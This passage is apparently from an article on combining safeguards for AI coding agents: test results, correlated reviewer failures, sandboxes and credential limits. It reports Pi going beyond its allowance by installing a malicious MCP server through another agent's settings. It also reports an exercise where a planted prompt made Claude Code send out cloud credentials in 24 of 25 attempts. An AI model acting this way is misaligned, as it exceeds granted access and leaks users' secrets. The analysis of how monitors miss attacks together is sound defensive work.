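The modified Pi passed every test of its three safeguards, and Claude Code did too when Gore added the same safeguards by hand. Distributing them with the agent therefore didn't make them less effective. The percentages don't measure protection against real attacks, because each test checked only whether a safeguard worked at a basic level. Each test accounts for more than four percentage points, and one researcher wrote, ran and scored all the tests.

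A fourth safeguard, a filter for malicious text, didn't improve the score of either commercial agent. It reacted in only one of the nine tests designed for it, and it misclassified the skill scanner as an attack, which stopped the scan. Gore left the filter out of the modified Pi. The skill scanner took about two to eight minutes for checks that an unprotected agent finished in under 30 seconds. That delay is tolerable for a skill that a developer installs once, but it would be unworkable for every command.

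During the tests, Gore asked the unmodified Pi to install a malicious MCP server. Pi had no built-in way to do this, so it searched the computer, found a copy of Claude Code and installed the server there. A sandbox limited to the project folder would have prevented this accident by keeping Pi from changing Claude Code's settings.

### How the layers combine

If one safeguard misses a share m₁ of harmful actions and a second misses m₂, it is tempting to multiply the two. Two reviewers that each miss 7% would then let through only 0.49%. The correct formula is

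P(both miss) = m₁ × P(second misses | first missed)

The share of actions that both safeguards miss equals m₁ × m₂ only if the second does as well on the actions the first missed as on the others. If both reviewers miss the same 7% of actions, 7% still get through, about 14 times the 0.49% that multiplying the two rates gives.

In the tester study, Anthropic reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused six that auto mode allowed. Those six were 5% of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, whereas the testers caught 13.6% of all the commands. If the failures had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to catch as well.

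Two models that read the same text are likely to share more failures than a model and a sandbox. Neither model can check a script's contents if the command doesn't show them. A second model's review may therefore add delay without catching much more, whereas a sandbox doesn't depend on recognizing the danger.

In an authorized exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic persuaded an employee to give Claude Code a prepared prompt that included an instruction to send out cloud credentials. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Defenses that rely on the user's wishes all fail in this case because the instruction came from the user, which left nothing unusual for the model or a reviewer to notice. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the network and on access to the credentials could have stopped it.

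A sandbox and a reviewer can still both allow the same harmful action, such as sending data to an approved address for a purpose that the user seems to have allowed. Attackers who know both safeguards will look for such cases, so the two may fail together more often in a real attack than in a test.

Limiting credentials reduces the loss even when every other safeguard fails. In the earlier worked example, the expected loss from unsupervised work was $6,000 a month. A reviewer that misses 7% of attacks, as in the Apollo tests, would reduce this to $420. Removing the valuable credentials would reduce it to $240, and doing both would reduce it to about $17. If an attacker found an attack that the reviewer always missed, the expected loss would rise to $240 a month with the valuable credentials removed, and to $6,000 with them still in place.
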